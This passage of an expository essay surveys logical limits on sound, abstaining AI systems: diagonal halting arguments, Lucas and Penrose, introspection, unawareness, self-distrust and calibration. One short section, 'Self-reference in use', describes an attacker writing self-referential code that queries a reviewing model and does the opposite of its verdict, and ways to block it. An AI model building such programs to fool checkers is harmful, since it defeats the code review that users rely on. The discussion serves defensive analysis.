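Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that are allowed some error. They call A calibrated if, for every program and input on which it outputs "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's own chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". Here p is how often A gives the verdict over repeated runs, not a confidence that it states. They conclude that for any calibrated A that always stops, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

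The program, Q, repeatedly runs A on Q's own text and compares how often A outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. Q continues until a statistical test decides which frequency is higher, with at most a 1% chance of error. Q then loops forever if A's frequency is higher and stops if it is lower.

| How often A outputs "halts" (p) | Q's actual chance of halting | Chance that calibration allows |
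|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, because the test rarely finishes | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| Never | At least 0.99 | Any |

Only the last row is consistent, so a calibrated A never outputs "halts" for Q. But the proof does not show that A always abstains. Q may fail to halt up to 1% of the time, so with a tolerance of 25 percentage points, A could output "does not halt" on up to 26% of its runs.

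A larger problem is that this condition is far stronger than ordinary calibration, which compares probabilities with frequencies over many cases and allows individual forecasts to be far off. Panigrahy and Sharan require a nearly correct probability for each program on which A ever gives a verdict. A program without random choices halts with probability 0 or 1. If it halts, A must output "halts" either never or at least 75% of the time. If it does not halt, A can output "halts" at most 25% of the time. A user who asked repeatedly and accepted only a verdict that A gave on most runs would almost never be wrong about such programs. The condition is therefore close to soundness with some noise added, and the theorem does not show that ordinary calibration is incompatible with human-level reasoning.

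### What the user's proof assumes

The argument for the main theorem has five steps.

1. A is a program, so a programmer can build G from it.
2. If A is sound, G is well-behaved and A never outputs that it is.
3. A is in fact sound.
4. Its users assume that it is sound.
5. The users therefore have a provably correct solution that A cannot give.

The first two steps are secure, and the third and fourth are the conditions of the theorem. The fifth is open to question, because the user has proved only that G is well-behaved *if* A is sound. To conclude that G is well-behaved, the user assumes that A is sound, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that assumption whatever its basis. Testing A on a million programs would give the user evidence of soundness but no proof. By the paper's definition, a person who trusts A on a whim is equally able to solve G, provided that A is sound. If A is unsound, the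 user may be wrong too. In the simple version, A could certify G, G would loop forever, and the user would still conclude that it stops.

Some users could prove that G is well-behaved. Suppose A certifies a program only after finding a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program always stops. A user who accepts the axioms of set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, which implies that G is well-behaved. But their advantage over A comes from the stronger axioms, and another machine that used them could find the same proof.

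For the simple version of G, the user does not need to trust A. If A always stops and makes no random choices, the user can run it on G, see that it abstains, and infer from G's text that G stops. The user has an advantage over A because the user answers after A does, and the user's answer does not affect what G does. The full version requires trust because nobody can try G on all its inputs.

A system that assumed its own soundness could follow the user's proof and conclude that G is well-behaved, but giving that verdict would make the assumption false. It can still prove that if A is sound, G is well-behaved. A language model could add this as a comment to its "I don't know" and leave the user to draw the conclusion. This works only if G ignores the comment, and a programmer could write another version of G that reacts to it.

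Designers can also extend A by hand to output "well-behaved" for G. The new system is still sound and answers one more question. But as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, it is a different program, from which a programmer can build a new G. Every further extension has the same problem. Still, for any yes-or-no question, some sound system answers it correctly and abstains on everything else.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

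In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher John Lucas (1961) used a similar construction to argue that the human mind is not a machine. For any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a sentence that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this sentence". The machine cannot prove it, but Lucas argued that a person can see that it is true, so the person's mind is not that machine. He also considered a machine that keeps adding such sentences to its axioms by a fixed rule. Because the rule is part of the machine, the enlarged machine has an unprovable sentence of its own.

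Turing had already objected that a person can defeat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that a single failure, even on a trivial question, is enough to show that a mind differs from a given machine.

Lucas's argument requires the person to know that the machine is consistent, and he asked, "by what right can we do this?" He answered that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it in order to think at all. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the standard reply, which is that this assumes the ability in dispute. Suppose a sound formal system F captures a person's reasoning. F can prove "if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", but not that F is consistent. The person may be in the same position, because F could be as complex as a brain and its consistency impossible to see.

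People also have blind spots of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts Whiteley's 1962 reply, which proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. The sentence is therefore true, and other people can consistently assert it.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a subtler argument in 1994. Suppose a person knows that a formal system F captures their reasoning and that this reasoning is sound. They then know that F remains sound when "I am F" is added as an axiom, so they accept the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system. But they now reason exactly as the enlarged system does, and that system cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human reasoning.

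Chalmers derives a contradiction without assuming that any formal system captures a person's reasoning. He assumes only that the person is certain of their own consistency, can do arithmetic and reasons about their own beliefs in three ordinary ways. His argument resembles the proof of Löb's theorem, and he concludes that we must reject the assumption of certainty. The derivation applies only if the diagonal lemma covers sentences about the person's beliefs, and Alexander's machine does not meet that condition.

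*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find versions of the Lucas and Penrose arguments not fully convincing, but disagree about what is wrong with them. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended, and he takes this to dismantle both arguments. He describes a procedure that gives, for each number n, a proof that n does not encode a derivation of a contradiction. Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always works. To conclude from this the single statement that no number encodes a contradiction, it would also have to prove that whatever it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. The user's proof about G also needs a general premise, that the system is sound, which is stronger than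 consistency.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the main objection to Lucas's argument because their users have to trust only A, not themselves. They also don't claim that humans reason better than machines overall. But their proof isn't specific to humans, since a second AI system that assumed A was sound could solve G just as easily. A system falls short of their standard for human-level reasoning if it can't answer a question built to defeat it, and Whiteley's sentence suggests that a person would fail a comparable test.

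### Self-reference in use

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case and accept that a sound, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also speculate that programs may call a general-purpose system on questions about themselves. Many programs already call language models, so a model that reviews code may well have to judge a program that calls the same model. The call alone is harmless, since a sound A can certify a program that queries A and then stops whatever the verdict is. The difficulty arises when a program queries A about its own behaviour and then does the opposite of what A predicts, and programmers have little reason to write such a program except to defeat the checker.

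An attacker who wrote such a program would gain only an abstention from a sound checker. Deployed models are not sound, though, and a model that wrongly certified R would trigger the harm it was supposed to rule out. Rejecting every program that visibly calls the checker would block the simplest attacks, but the checker could then judge fewer programs. This rule would not stop a program that contained a disguised copy of the checker, though an attacker would need access to the model's weights to build one.

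## Knowing that one does not know

A system that cannot answer a question is still useful if it recognises that it cannot. In *epistemic logic*, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, an agent has *negative introspection* if, whenever it does not know p, it knows that it does not. It has *positive introspection* if, whenever it knows p, it knows that it does. With Kp for "the agent knows p", the two principles are

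positive: Kp → KKp

negative: ¬Kp → K¬Kp.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog would never bark. Zoe hears clucking, so two situations remain possible, a hen with a dog and a hen without one. In this kind of model, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation that its information leaves open. Zoe therefore knows that there is a hen. She does not know whether there is a dog, and because this is true in both situations, she knows that she does not know.

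Philosophers dispute positive introspection. Jaakko Hintikka, who founded this approach in 1962, accepted it, while Timothy Williamson argued that it fails for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation. San reports in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that negative introspection has hardly any defenders among philosophers. Computer scientists and economists, however, often assume it for idealised agents.

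An ordinary mistake is enough to violate negative introspection. If Zoe hears a recording of a hen and takes it for a real one, she thinks she knows that there is a hen, but she does not know this, because there is none. If an agent with negative introspection made such a mistake about p, it would know, and therefore believe, that it does not know p. But it would also believe that it does know p, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. An agent with negative introspection and consistent beliefs can therefore never wrongly think that it knows something. If it answered only when it thought it knew, it would never give a wrong answer.

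### Listing one's own ignorance

A factive machine of the kind Alexander studies knows only truths. Such a machine cannot have negative introspection if its list of known sentences includes every theorem of Peano arithmetic. With negative introspection, it would also list "I do not know φ" for every sentence φ that it does not know, and only for those.

1. Take any program and input, and let φ be "this program halts on this input".
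2. If the program halts, arithmetic can prove φ by writing out the run step by step, so the machine eventually lists φ.
3. If the program never halts, φ is false. The machine does not know φ, so it eventually lists "I do not know φ".
4. Anyone could therefore solve the halting problem by waiting for one of these two sentences to appear.

No program can solve the halting problem, so no such machine exists. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives a similar argument for an agent that believes exactly the theorems of an undecidable logic, and concludes that no algorithm can provide negative introspection. Positive introspection doesn't have this problem, since a program can add "I know φ" each time it lists φ.

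The machine must fail to report its ignorance in infinitely many cases. If only finitely many reports were missing, a programmer could add them by hand, and the completed list would again solve the halting problem.

Alexander's machine that knows it is factive can infer that it does not know φ whenever it can disprove φ. For example, it knows that it does not know that 2 + 2 = 5. For sentences of arithmetic, it can infer nothing more about its ignorance, because its assumptions are also consistent with an agent that knows every truth. It therefore cannot report ignorance of open questions, where such a report would be useful.

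A machine with more limited knowledge can escape the argument. *Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives the example of a database with finitely many facts, which can correctly report that any other sentence is not stored. But these reports cover only what is stored, not whether it is true, so the database will return a false entry like any other.

The proof still applies to a machine that fails to draw some consequences of what it knows, as long as the machine lists every true statement that a program halts and no false ones.

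A system with a time limit can always report truthfully that it has not found an answer in M steps. This does not establish that it is ignorant in the sense used in the proof, because it might find the answer on the next step. No formula for choosing M removes this uncertainty. If a program could calculate, for each sentence, how long to search before concluding that no proof exists, it could decide which sentences are theorems. A system can still use a time limit to decide when to output "I don't know", but the user cannot be sure from that output whether more time would have helped.

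### Truths one cannot know one is missing

A different limit applies to sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not know that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that nobody can coherently assert a sentence of this form, although it may be true. Nobody can know it either:

1. Suppose an agent knows "p, and I do not know p".
2. It then knows both halves, so it knows p.
3. What it knows is true, so the second half is true and it does not know p. This contradicts line 2.

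Frederic Fitch published this reasoning in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the logician Alonzo Church had sent it to him in 1945 as an anonymous referee. Philosophers discuss it mainly because it refutes the view that every truth is knowable, unless every truth is already known. If some truth p is unknown, then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is a truth that nobody can know.

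Suppose there is no dog in Zoe's yard, but Zoe does not know this. A neighbour who looks over the fence can know that the sentence "there is no dog, and Zoe does not know it" is true, but Zoe cannot, because learning the first half would make the second half false. She can still know that she does not know *whether* there is a dog, because this means only that she does not know that there is one and does not know that there isn't.

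To abstain, a system needs to know only that it lacks the answer, not what the answer is. Fitch's argument therefore sets no limit on abstention. It rules out a list of the system's gaps that also contains the missing facts, but abstention does not require such a list.

A reasoner with imperfect deduction might store the sentence "p, and I do not know p" without inferring p from it. The argument would then stop at line 2, but making that one inference would restore it. Williamson and Mark Jago have also found versions of the argument that do not assume that an agent who knows a conjunction knows its parts.

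An argument closely related to Fitch's bears more directly on negative introspection. It concerns two weak principles. If an agent knows p, it could know that it does, and if it does not know p, it could know that it does not. San proves that these principles together imply full positive and negative introspection, so anyone who rejects negative introspection as a general law must also reject at least one of them. The proof assumes that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, though San reports that considerably weaker assumptions are enough.

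### Possibilities never considered

Zoe is uncertain about the dog, but she has considered it. *Unawareness* is the failure to consider a possibility at all. In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) describes it as a lack of conception, whereas uncertainty is a lack of information. The economist Oliver Hart once planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. He did not know that they would, and because he had never considered the possibility, he did not know that he did not know.

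*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) distinguishes not having thought of something from knowing that one does not know it. A doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. A question makes the hearer consider its subject. For a system that answers questions, the danger therefore lies in the possibilities the question leaves out, such as a disease that would explain the patient's symptoms but that neither the user nor the system has thought of.

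Economists usually represent uncertainty with a *state space*, the set of all the ways the world might be. An event is a set of states, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show why a state space seems able to represent unawareness. In the story, a dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl if the intruder were another dog. Watson would understand either sound, but he misses the significance of silence.

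| What happened | What Watson hears | What he considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| A human intruded | Barking | A human intruder |
| A dog intruded | Howling | A dog intruder |
| Nobody intruded | Nothing | All three |

When nobody has intruded, Watson does not know that a human has. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he considers it possible that a human has intruded, and if one had, he would know it. Negative introspection therefore fails, as it should for someone who has overlooked a possibility.

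Dekel and colleagues try a definition on which Watson is unaware of an event if he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. He is then unaware of a human intruder only in the state with no intruder, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody intruded" are the same event in this model. In every state, Watson knows that he does not know that nobody intruded, which makes him aware of that event. In the model, he is thus aware that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular, which makes no sense.

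Dekel and colleagues prove that no better definition of unawareness would help. They require three things of an agent that is unaware of an event E:

- It does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- It is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- It never knows, in any state, that it is unaware of E in particular.

The proof also uses the usual assumption that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose the agent is unaware of E. The second condition implies that it is also unaware of being unaware of E. The first condition then implies that it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. But by the third condition, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state, so the agent must know it. This is a contradiction, so the agent cannot be unaware of anything.

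The theorem limits what a state-space model can represent, not what agents can do. In such a model, sentences that are true in the same states count as one event, so an agent that knows one trivial truth knows them all. A reasoner with imperfect deduction may know "p or not p" but not recognise a complicated sentence that is just as certain, so it violates the usual assumption and the proof does not apply to it. Dropping that assumption does not remove the problem entirely, because Dekel and colleagues show that if an agent that is aware of something must at least know the trivial truths about it, then an agent unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

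Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, object that the three conditions need not hold in every state. Some states in a model only describe what the agent imagines, and an imagined state need not obey the rules for real ones. They construct a three-state model in which the conditions hold in the real state and the agent is still unaware of something. This is a good objection to the proof, but they also give a new proof whose assumptions need to hold only in the real state. It assumes that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. An event E is the same set of states as "E and a tautology", so an agent aware of E is aware of the tautology. The tautology is the negation of a contradiction, so the agent is also aware of the contradiction. The contradiction is the same event as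 "a contradiction and F", for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it, and argue that the assumption fails for two of these. In the original Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had the concepts he needed to think about the silent dog but did not attend to it. A reminder was enough to correct this, though it would not have helped someone who lacked the concept of a dog.

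Later models avoid the theorem by giving agents less complete descriptions of the world. Schipper uses one example to compare several of them. A firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower that value by $20, and a potential buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the possibility the other knows about. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 model keeps a single set of states but attaches to each state a list of the sentences each agent is aware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is on that agent's list.

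*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several state spaces. This example has four. One describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, two describe only one of them, and the last describes neither. The owner considers possible only states from the space that describes only the lawsuit, where statements about the innovation are neither true nor false. The statement "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is then no longer true in every state of every space, which blocks the contradiction. *Unawareness of Theorems* adapts this approach to imperfect deduction by agents who overlook theorems but are otherwise rational.

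Whoever builds one of these models has to include the possibility that the agent overlooks. Schipper notes that showing Fagin and Halpern's version to the buyer would make the buyer aware of the lawsuit. An agent therefore cannot use such a model to find out what it has overlooked. It can know that it has probably overlooked something, which Dekel and colleagues accept as plausible. But that knowledge applies equally to every question, so it gives a system no reason to abstain on one rather than another. To help the system decide when to abstain, its doubt would have to vary from question to question, for example with how often overlooked possibilities had caused errors on similar questions.

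## Whether a rational agent can believe itself unreliable

An agent can learn from its track record that it has been unreliable. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an *unreliable* judge, who tracks the truth poorly, from an *anti-reliable* one, who tends to be wrong. An agent that learns it is unreliable on a subject should become less confident. But Egan and Elga argue that no rational agent can consider itself an *anti-expert*, meaning an agent whose present beliefs on the subject are highly inaccurate.

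Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells an example in which Professor X, a geologist, studies Professor Z's record and reasonably concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are mostly wrong. Then she discovers that she is Professor Z. The record is now evidence against her own opinions, so she should change them, but once she does, the record no longer describes what she believes.

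### The arithmetic of self-distrust

An agent is *coherent* if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose an agent has answered ten yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a 90% probability of being right. It must then expect nine right answers, because the expected number is the sum of the ten probabilities. If it also believes that only three are right, it is incoherent.

The agent cannot even strongly suspect that it has made at least seven errors. Let q be the probability it gives to this. It must then expect at least 7q errors, but it expects only one, so q is at most 1/7, or about 14%. To accept that it has made seven errors, the agent has to lower its probabilities until they average 30%. It then gives the opposite answers an average probability of 70%, so it no longer thinks that its opinions are mostly wrong.

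Egan and Elga use the Brier score to prove bounds on self-distrust. A coherent agent that is certain of its own probabilities always expects a score at least as good as 0.25, the score it would get by answering 50% to everything. It can therefore believe that it does no better than a coin toss, but it can't expect to do worse.

If an agent's record shows that its first impressions on a subject are usually wrong, it can correct for this by believing the opposite. This fails when the record covers whatever the agent ends up believing, because the reversed opinions are then suspect too. Egan and Elga advise suspending judgement in that case, as the only stable response. A system that answers questions would abstain on the whole subject.

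Even this advice fails in the most extreme case philosophers discuss, in which an agent is convinced that it will believe a statement if and only if the statement is false. If the agent suspends judgement, it does not believe the statement, which gives it a reason to think the statement is true.

### How well the agent must know its own opinions

The argument against self-ascribed anti-expertise assumes that the agent knows what its own probabilities are. An agent that is always certain and always right about them, and is also coherent, satisfies the principle

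P(A, given that P(A) = n) = n.

If an agent is certain what its own probabilities are, then its probability for A, given that its probability for A is n, is n. Christensen objects that rationality does not require such certainty. Even an agent with perfect introspection would need evidence that its introspection was perfect, and no evidence would justify complete certainty of that.

In his counterexample, psychologists have told a man that he probably gives himself about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the Messiah. Supposing that he does, he should still put the chance below one in a million, because far more people have such beliefs than could be right. It is therefore reasonable for him to violate the principle.

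The man can do this because he doubts that he holds the belief. Christensen also considers someone who plans a walk and suspects he is too optimistic about the weather. He gives sunshine a probability of 80% and is 90% sure that this is his probability. He also thinks that if his probability is 80%, sunshine is only 60% likely. To be coherent, his probability of sunshine would have to lie between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, but it is 0.8.

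Christensen therefore keeps Egan and Elga's central point in a weaker form. A coherent agent that knows its own opinions well cannot think poorly of them, but one with only a vague idea of its opinions can distrust them. The limit also applies to another person's opinions when they match the agent's own. If a man knows his wife's opinions about the weather, and they happen to match his, he cannot coherently regard hers as badly wrong. The same would apply to a system reviewing the opinions of a copy of itself.

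In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) objects that real people can become more rational by counting themselves anti-experts, and describes cases in which they do. This is compatible with the arithmetic. Someone who cannot get rid of a prejudice and believes it misleads him is incoherent, but he may act better than someone who trusts the same prejudice.

Ordinary unreliability raises a different difficulty. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) describes a man who does a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learns that the air contains too little oxygen. People short of oxygen make many mistakes while feeling perfectly clear-headed, so he should become much less confident in his result. But the principle that one should respond to evidence of one's own unreliability is a disputed philosophical claim, and philosophers are often wrong about those,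 so anyone who follows the principle must also doubt it.

One proposed solution is to keep following the principle because it seems likely to produce accurate beliefs, even while doubting that those beliefs are rational. It draws on David Lewis, who argued in 1971 that if we use a reasonable method of forming beliefs to estimate how accurate different methods are, no rival should come out as more accurate. Christensen argues that believing in this way can be rational, but that this appeal to accuracy cannot succeed as a defence of it.

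### Certainty of one's own calibration

A *Bayesian* agent starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every course of events it considers, and updates these probabilities on what it observes. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagined a weather forecaster of this kind who learns each day whether it rained before making the next forecast. Days can be picked out by any rule that uses only information available before the day's weather, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%". Dawid proved that, for any such rule, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days on those days shrinks to zero.

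If rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the error has an expected value of zero whatever happened before, so errors on different days are uncorrelated. Each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average error over n days chosen in advance therefore has a variance of at most 1/(4n), which approaches zero as n grows. Dawid's full proof shows that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the average error approaching zero, even if the choice of each day depends on earlier outcomes.

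An awkward consequence of the result is that a coherent forecaster cannot recalibrate its forecasts, even after a very poor record. Suppose the forecaster also names a median temperature for each day, so that the actual temperature has a 50% chance of exceeding it. If the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster has seen an outcome to which it gave a probability below one in a billion. Yet it still gives the next temperature a 50% chance of exceeding its median. Dawid writes, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent," because the forecaster has already used the whole record in choosing that median, and any further correction would depart from its prior.

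The theorem depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reports that without feedback, a coherent agent expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. For example, a system might give 70% to each of 100 answers while thinking it equally likely that 50 or 90 of them are right. It is coherent, because the expected number is 70, but certain that it is miscalibrated. If someone told it after each answer whether the answer was right, it would soon learn which case it was in and move its later probabilities towards 50% or 90%. Dawid's forecaster is certain of becoming calibrated because it expects to learn in this way.

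Dawid found that certainty unreasonable, since real forecasters know they are rarely well calibrated. Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment printed with the paper, that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, and so, by Dawid's theorem, is certain of being calibrated.

### A sequence that defeats a given forecaster

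Dawid left open whether some coherent prior might produce calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence of weather. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none does. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, the chance of rain is x + 0.5 if x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x otherwise. This chance never equals x, so if a forecast of x keeps recurring, the frequency of rain on those days approaches a number other than x.

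*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a version without chance, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. The effect occurs with a standard Bayesian rule that forecasts snow with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r snowy days out of n.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of snow | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
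| Weather | No snow | Snow | No snow | Snow | No snow | Snow |

It never snows on days with a forecast of 50% and always snows on days with a lower forecast. The pattern is obvious, but this forecasting rule misses it because it only counts snowy days and ignores their order. A cleverer forecaster would predict the alternation, but the same method would then produce a different sequence to defeat it. This is another diagonal argument, in which the weather does the opposite of the forecast.

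The error in the table shows up only in a test that separates forecasts of 49.9% from forecasts of 50%. The forecasts approach 50% and it snows on half the days, so a test that grouped all forecasts near 50% would miss the error. A logical inductor's probabilities settle near the threshold in the same way when it evaluates sentences about its own probabilities.

### The charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that such failures are more than isolated exceptions. He considers an agent that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and after each digit states the probability that the whole sequence is periodic. No finite stretch of digits settles the question. The agent is *open-minded* if, whatever it has seen so far, further digits could still move its probability to either side of 50%.

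An adversary can show an open-minded agent digits that push its probability above 50%, then digits that push it below, and repeat this forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer. Yet the agent's prior assigns probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it fails to reach the truth.

Belot proves that this set is also large in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of digits to build an endless sequence. A property is *typical* if the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it, whatever the first player does. The second player can defeat any open-minded agent by adding digits on each turn that make the agent change its mind. Failure of calibration is also typical in this sense for every forecaster. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires arrogance, because agents must be certain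 of success where failure is typical.

Typical sequences need not be probable. In the same game, the second player can add ever longer runs of ones and then of zeros, so the proportion of ones in a typical sequence never settles. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1. A fair coin therefore has probability zero of producing a typical sequence, and Belot's result gives no estimate of how often an agent would fail. It does show that the agent must give probability zero to a vast family of sequences, although no finite evidence rules the family out.

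Belot argues against banning open-minded priors as irrational. Under such a ban, he says, an observer of a possibly chaotic physical system would have to believe that some finite set of observations could permanently settle whether its behaviour was periodic. He adds that the ban would not help with the calibration failure, which affects every prior.

Other replies change the axioms of probability. Standard probability theory requires *countable additivity*: the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, develop Adam Elga's 2016 suggestion to require this only for finitely many events. An agent can then treat all whole numbers as equally likely to be picked, giving each probability zero even though one of them must be picked.

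Suppose such an agent assigns 50% probability to a fair coin being tossed forever and 50% to someone replacing it with a two-headed coin after N tosses, with all values of N equally likely. The probability that N falls within any finite stretch of tosses is zero, so the record so far is equally probable on both hypotheses and the agent stays at 50%. The agent is humble in that it knows it will never find out which hypothesis is true, but it would stay at 50% even after a million heads in a row.

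Under this reply, an agent who accepts countable additivity still cannot be modest in Belot's sense. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the probabilities proposed as an alternative by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart are deceptive rather than modest.

In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, Huttegger keeps the axiom and considers large but finite numbers of observations. After any finite number, an agent can still assign some probability to being far from the truth, so most of the apparent arrogance disappears. Huttegger concedes that the claim about infinite sequences needs careful interpretation. *Pride and Probability* shows that success is typical in Belot's sense for several classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not typical.

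### Passing the test without knowledge

The sequences that defeat a forecaster depend on what it will announce. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can come as close to calibration as desired on any sequence, provided that each day's event does not depend on the outcome of that day's random choice. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, point out that the guarantee fails if someone who controls the event sees the forecast first.

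A simple procedure of this kind forecasts only multiples of 10%. For each value, it keeps a balance, which is the number of rainy days so far on which it forecast that value minus the number those forecasts implied. If some value has a balance of zero, the procedure forecasts that value. Otherwise, it must have rained too often for the 0% forecasts and too rarely for the 100% forecasts, since the reverse cannot happen. Somewhere in that range there must then be two neighbouring values where it has rained too often for the lower and too rarely for the higher.

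Suppose the balance is +6 at 40% and −3 at 50%. The procedure forecasts 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. With these weights, rain tends to worsen the imbalance at 40% about as much as it corrects the one at 50%, and dry weather has the opposite effect. Over many days, the mismatch between forecasts and frequencies shrinks to roughly the width of the rounding, which can be made as small as desired.

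The procedure uses only its own past forecasts and their results, not meteorology, so passing a calibration test does not prove competence. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal sanity check, which can reveal problems but cannot rule them out.

Harder tests do not necessarily solve the problem. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that give a verdict by a fixed date and rarely fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He proved that an ignorant forecaster who knows such a test can pass it with high probability by randomising the forecasts, whatever the outcomes. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed a test that ignorant forecasters cannot reliably pass, but it has no fixed deadline for reaching a verdict.

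An agent's confidence in its own calibration is weak evidence that it is well calibrated, because that confidence comes from the prior whose quality is in doubt. Every coherent forecaster that receives feedback has this confidence, including Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days, so it cannot help a user tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Dawid thought the dilemma harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regard it as infallible and will modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. He recommended that human forecasters treat their own probabilities just as tentatively. He admitted that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards and that the revised forecasts are not guaranteed to be better calibrated.

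## How much a system can answer if it must never be wrong

A program that has to answer Yes or No to every question in an undecidable set gets infinitely many of them wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them from a list, and the corrected program would decide the set, which no program can do. Imamura treats this forced-answer case as standard and traces it to work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

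Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply similar reasoning to models that learn from examples. They represent the truth as a function f that gives one correct answer to each question. They number the questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let hᵢ be the model after it has learned the answers to all the questions before sᵢ. They then define f so that f(sᵢ) differs from hᵢ's answer to sᵢ, which makes the model wrong about something at every stage of its training. If f(sᵢ) differs from every answer that h₀ through hᵢ give to sᵢ, each stage is wrong on all but finitely many questions.

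The proof by Xu and colleagues does not support their conclusion that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models. The halting problem is a single set of questions that no program can answer without error, but in this proof the correct answers, f, depend on the model, and another program can compute f perfectly. f is constructed to contradict the model, like weather that always contradicts the forecast, and nothing suggests that the actual truth behaves this way. The same construction would equally defeat a person who answered new questions by following a fixed method of learning from examples.

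Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that if it answers even one question from outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some possible world. This is true, but it means only that examples alone never logically settle a new case. They also exempt models that consult databases or other outside sources, since these models get information about the correct answers beyond the training examples.

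### Provable and refutable sentences

A system that may abstain can always avoid errors. Imamura uses the classical notion of computable inseparability to determine how much such a system can answer without ever being wrong. Two sets with no members in common are *computably inseparable* if no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other.

Let A be the programs that output 1 when given their own text, and B the programs that output 0. Suppose a decidable set S contained all of A and none of B. We could then write a program r that outputs 0 if its input is in S and 1 otherwise, and run r on its own text. If r is in S, it outputs 0 and so belongs to B, but S contains nothing from B. If r is not in S, it outputs 1 and so belongs to A, but S contains all of A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such S exists.

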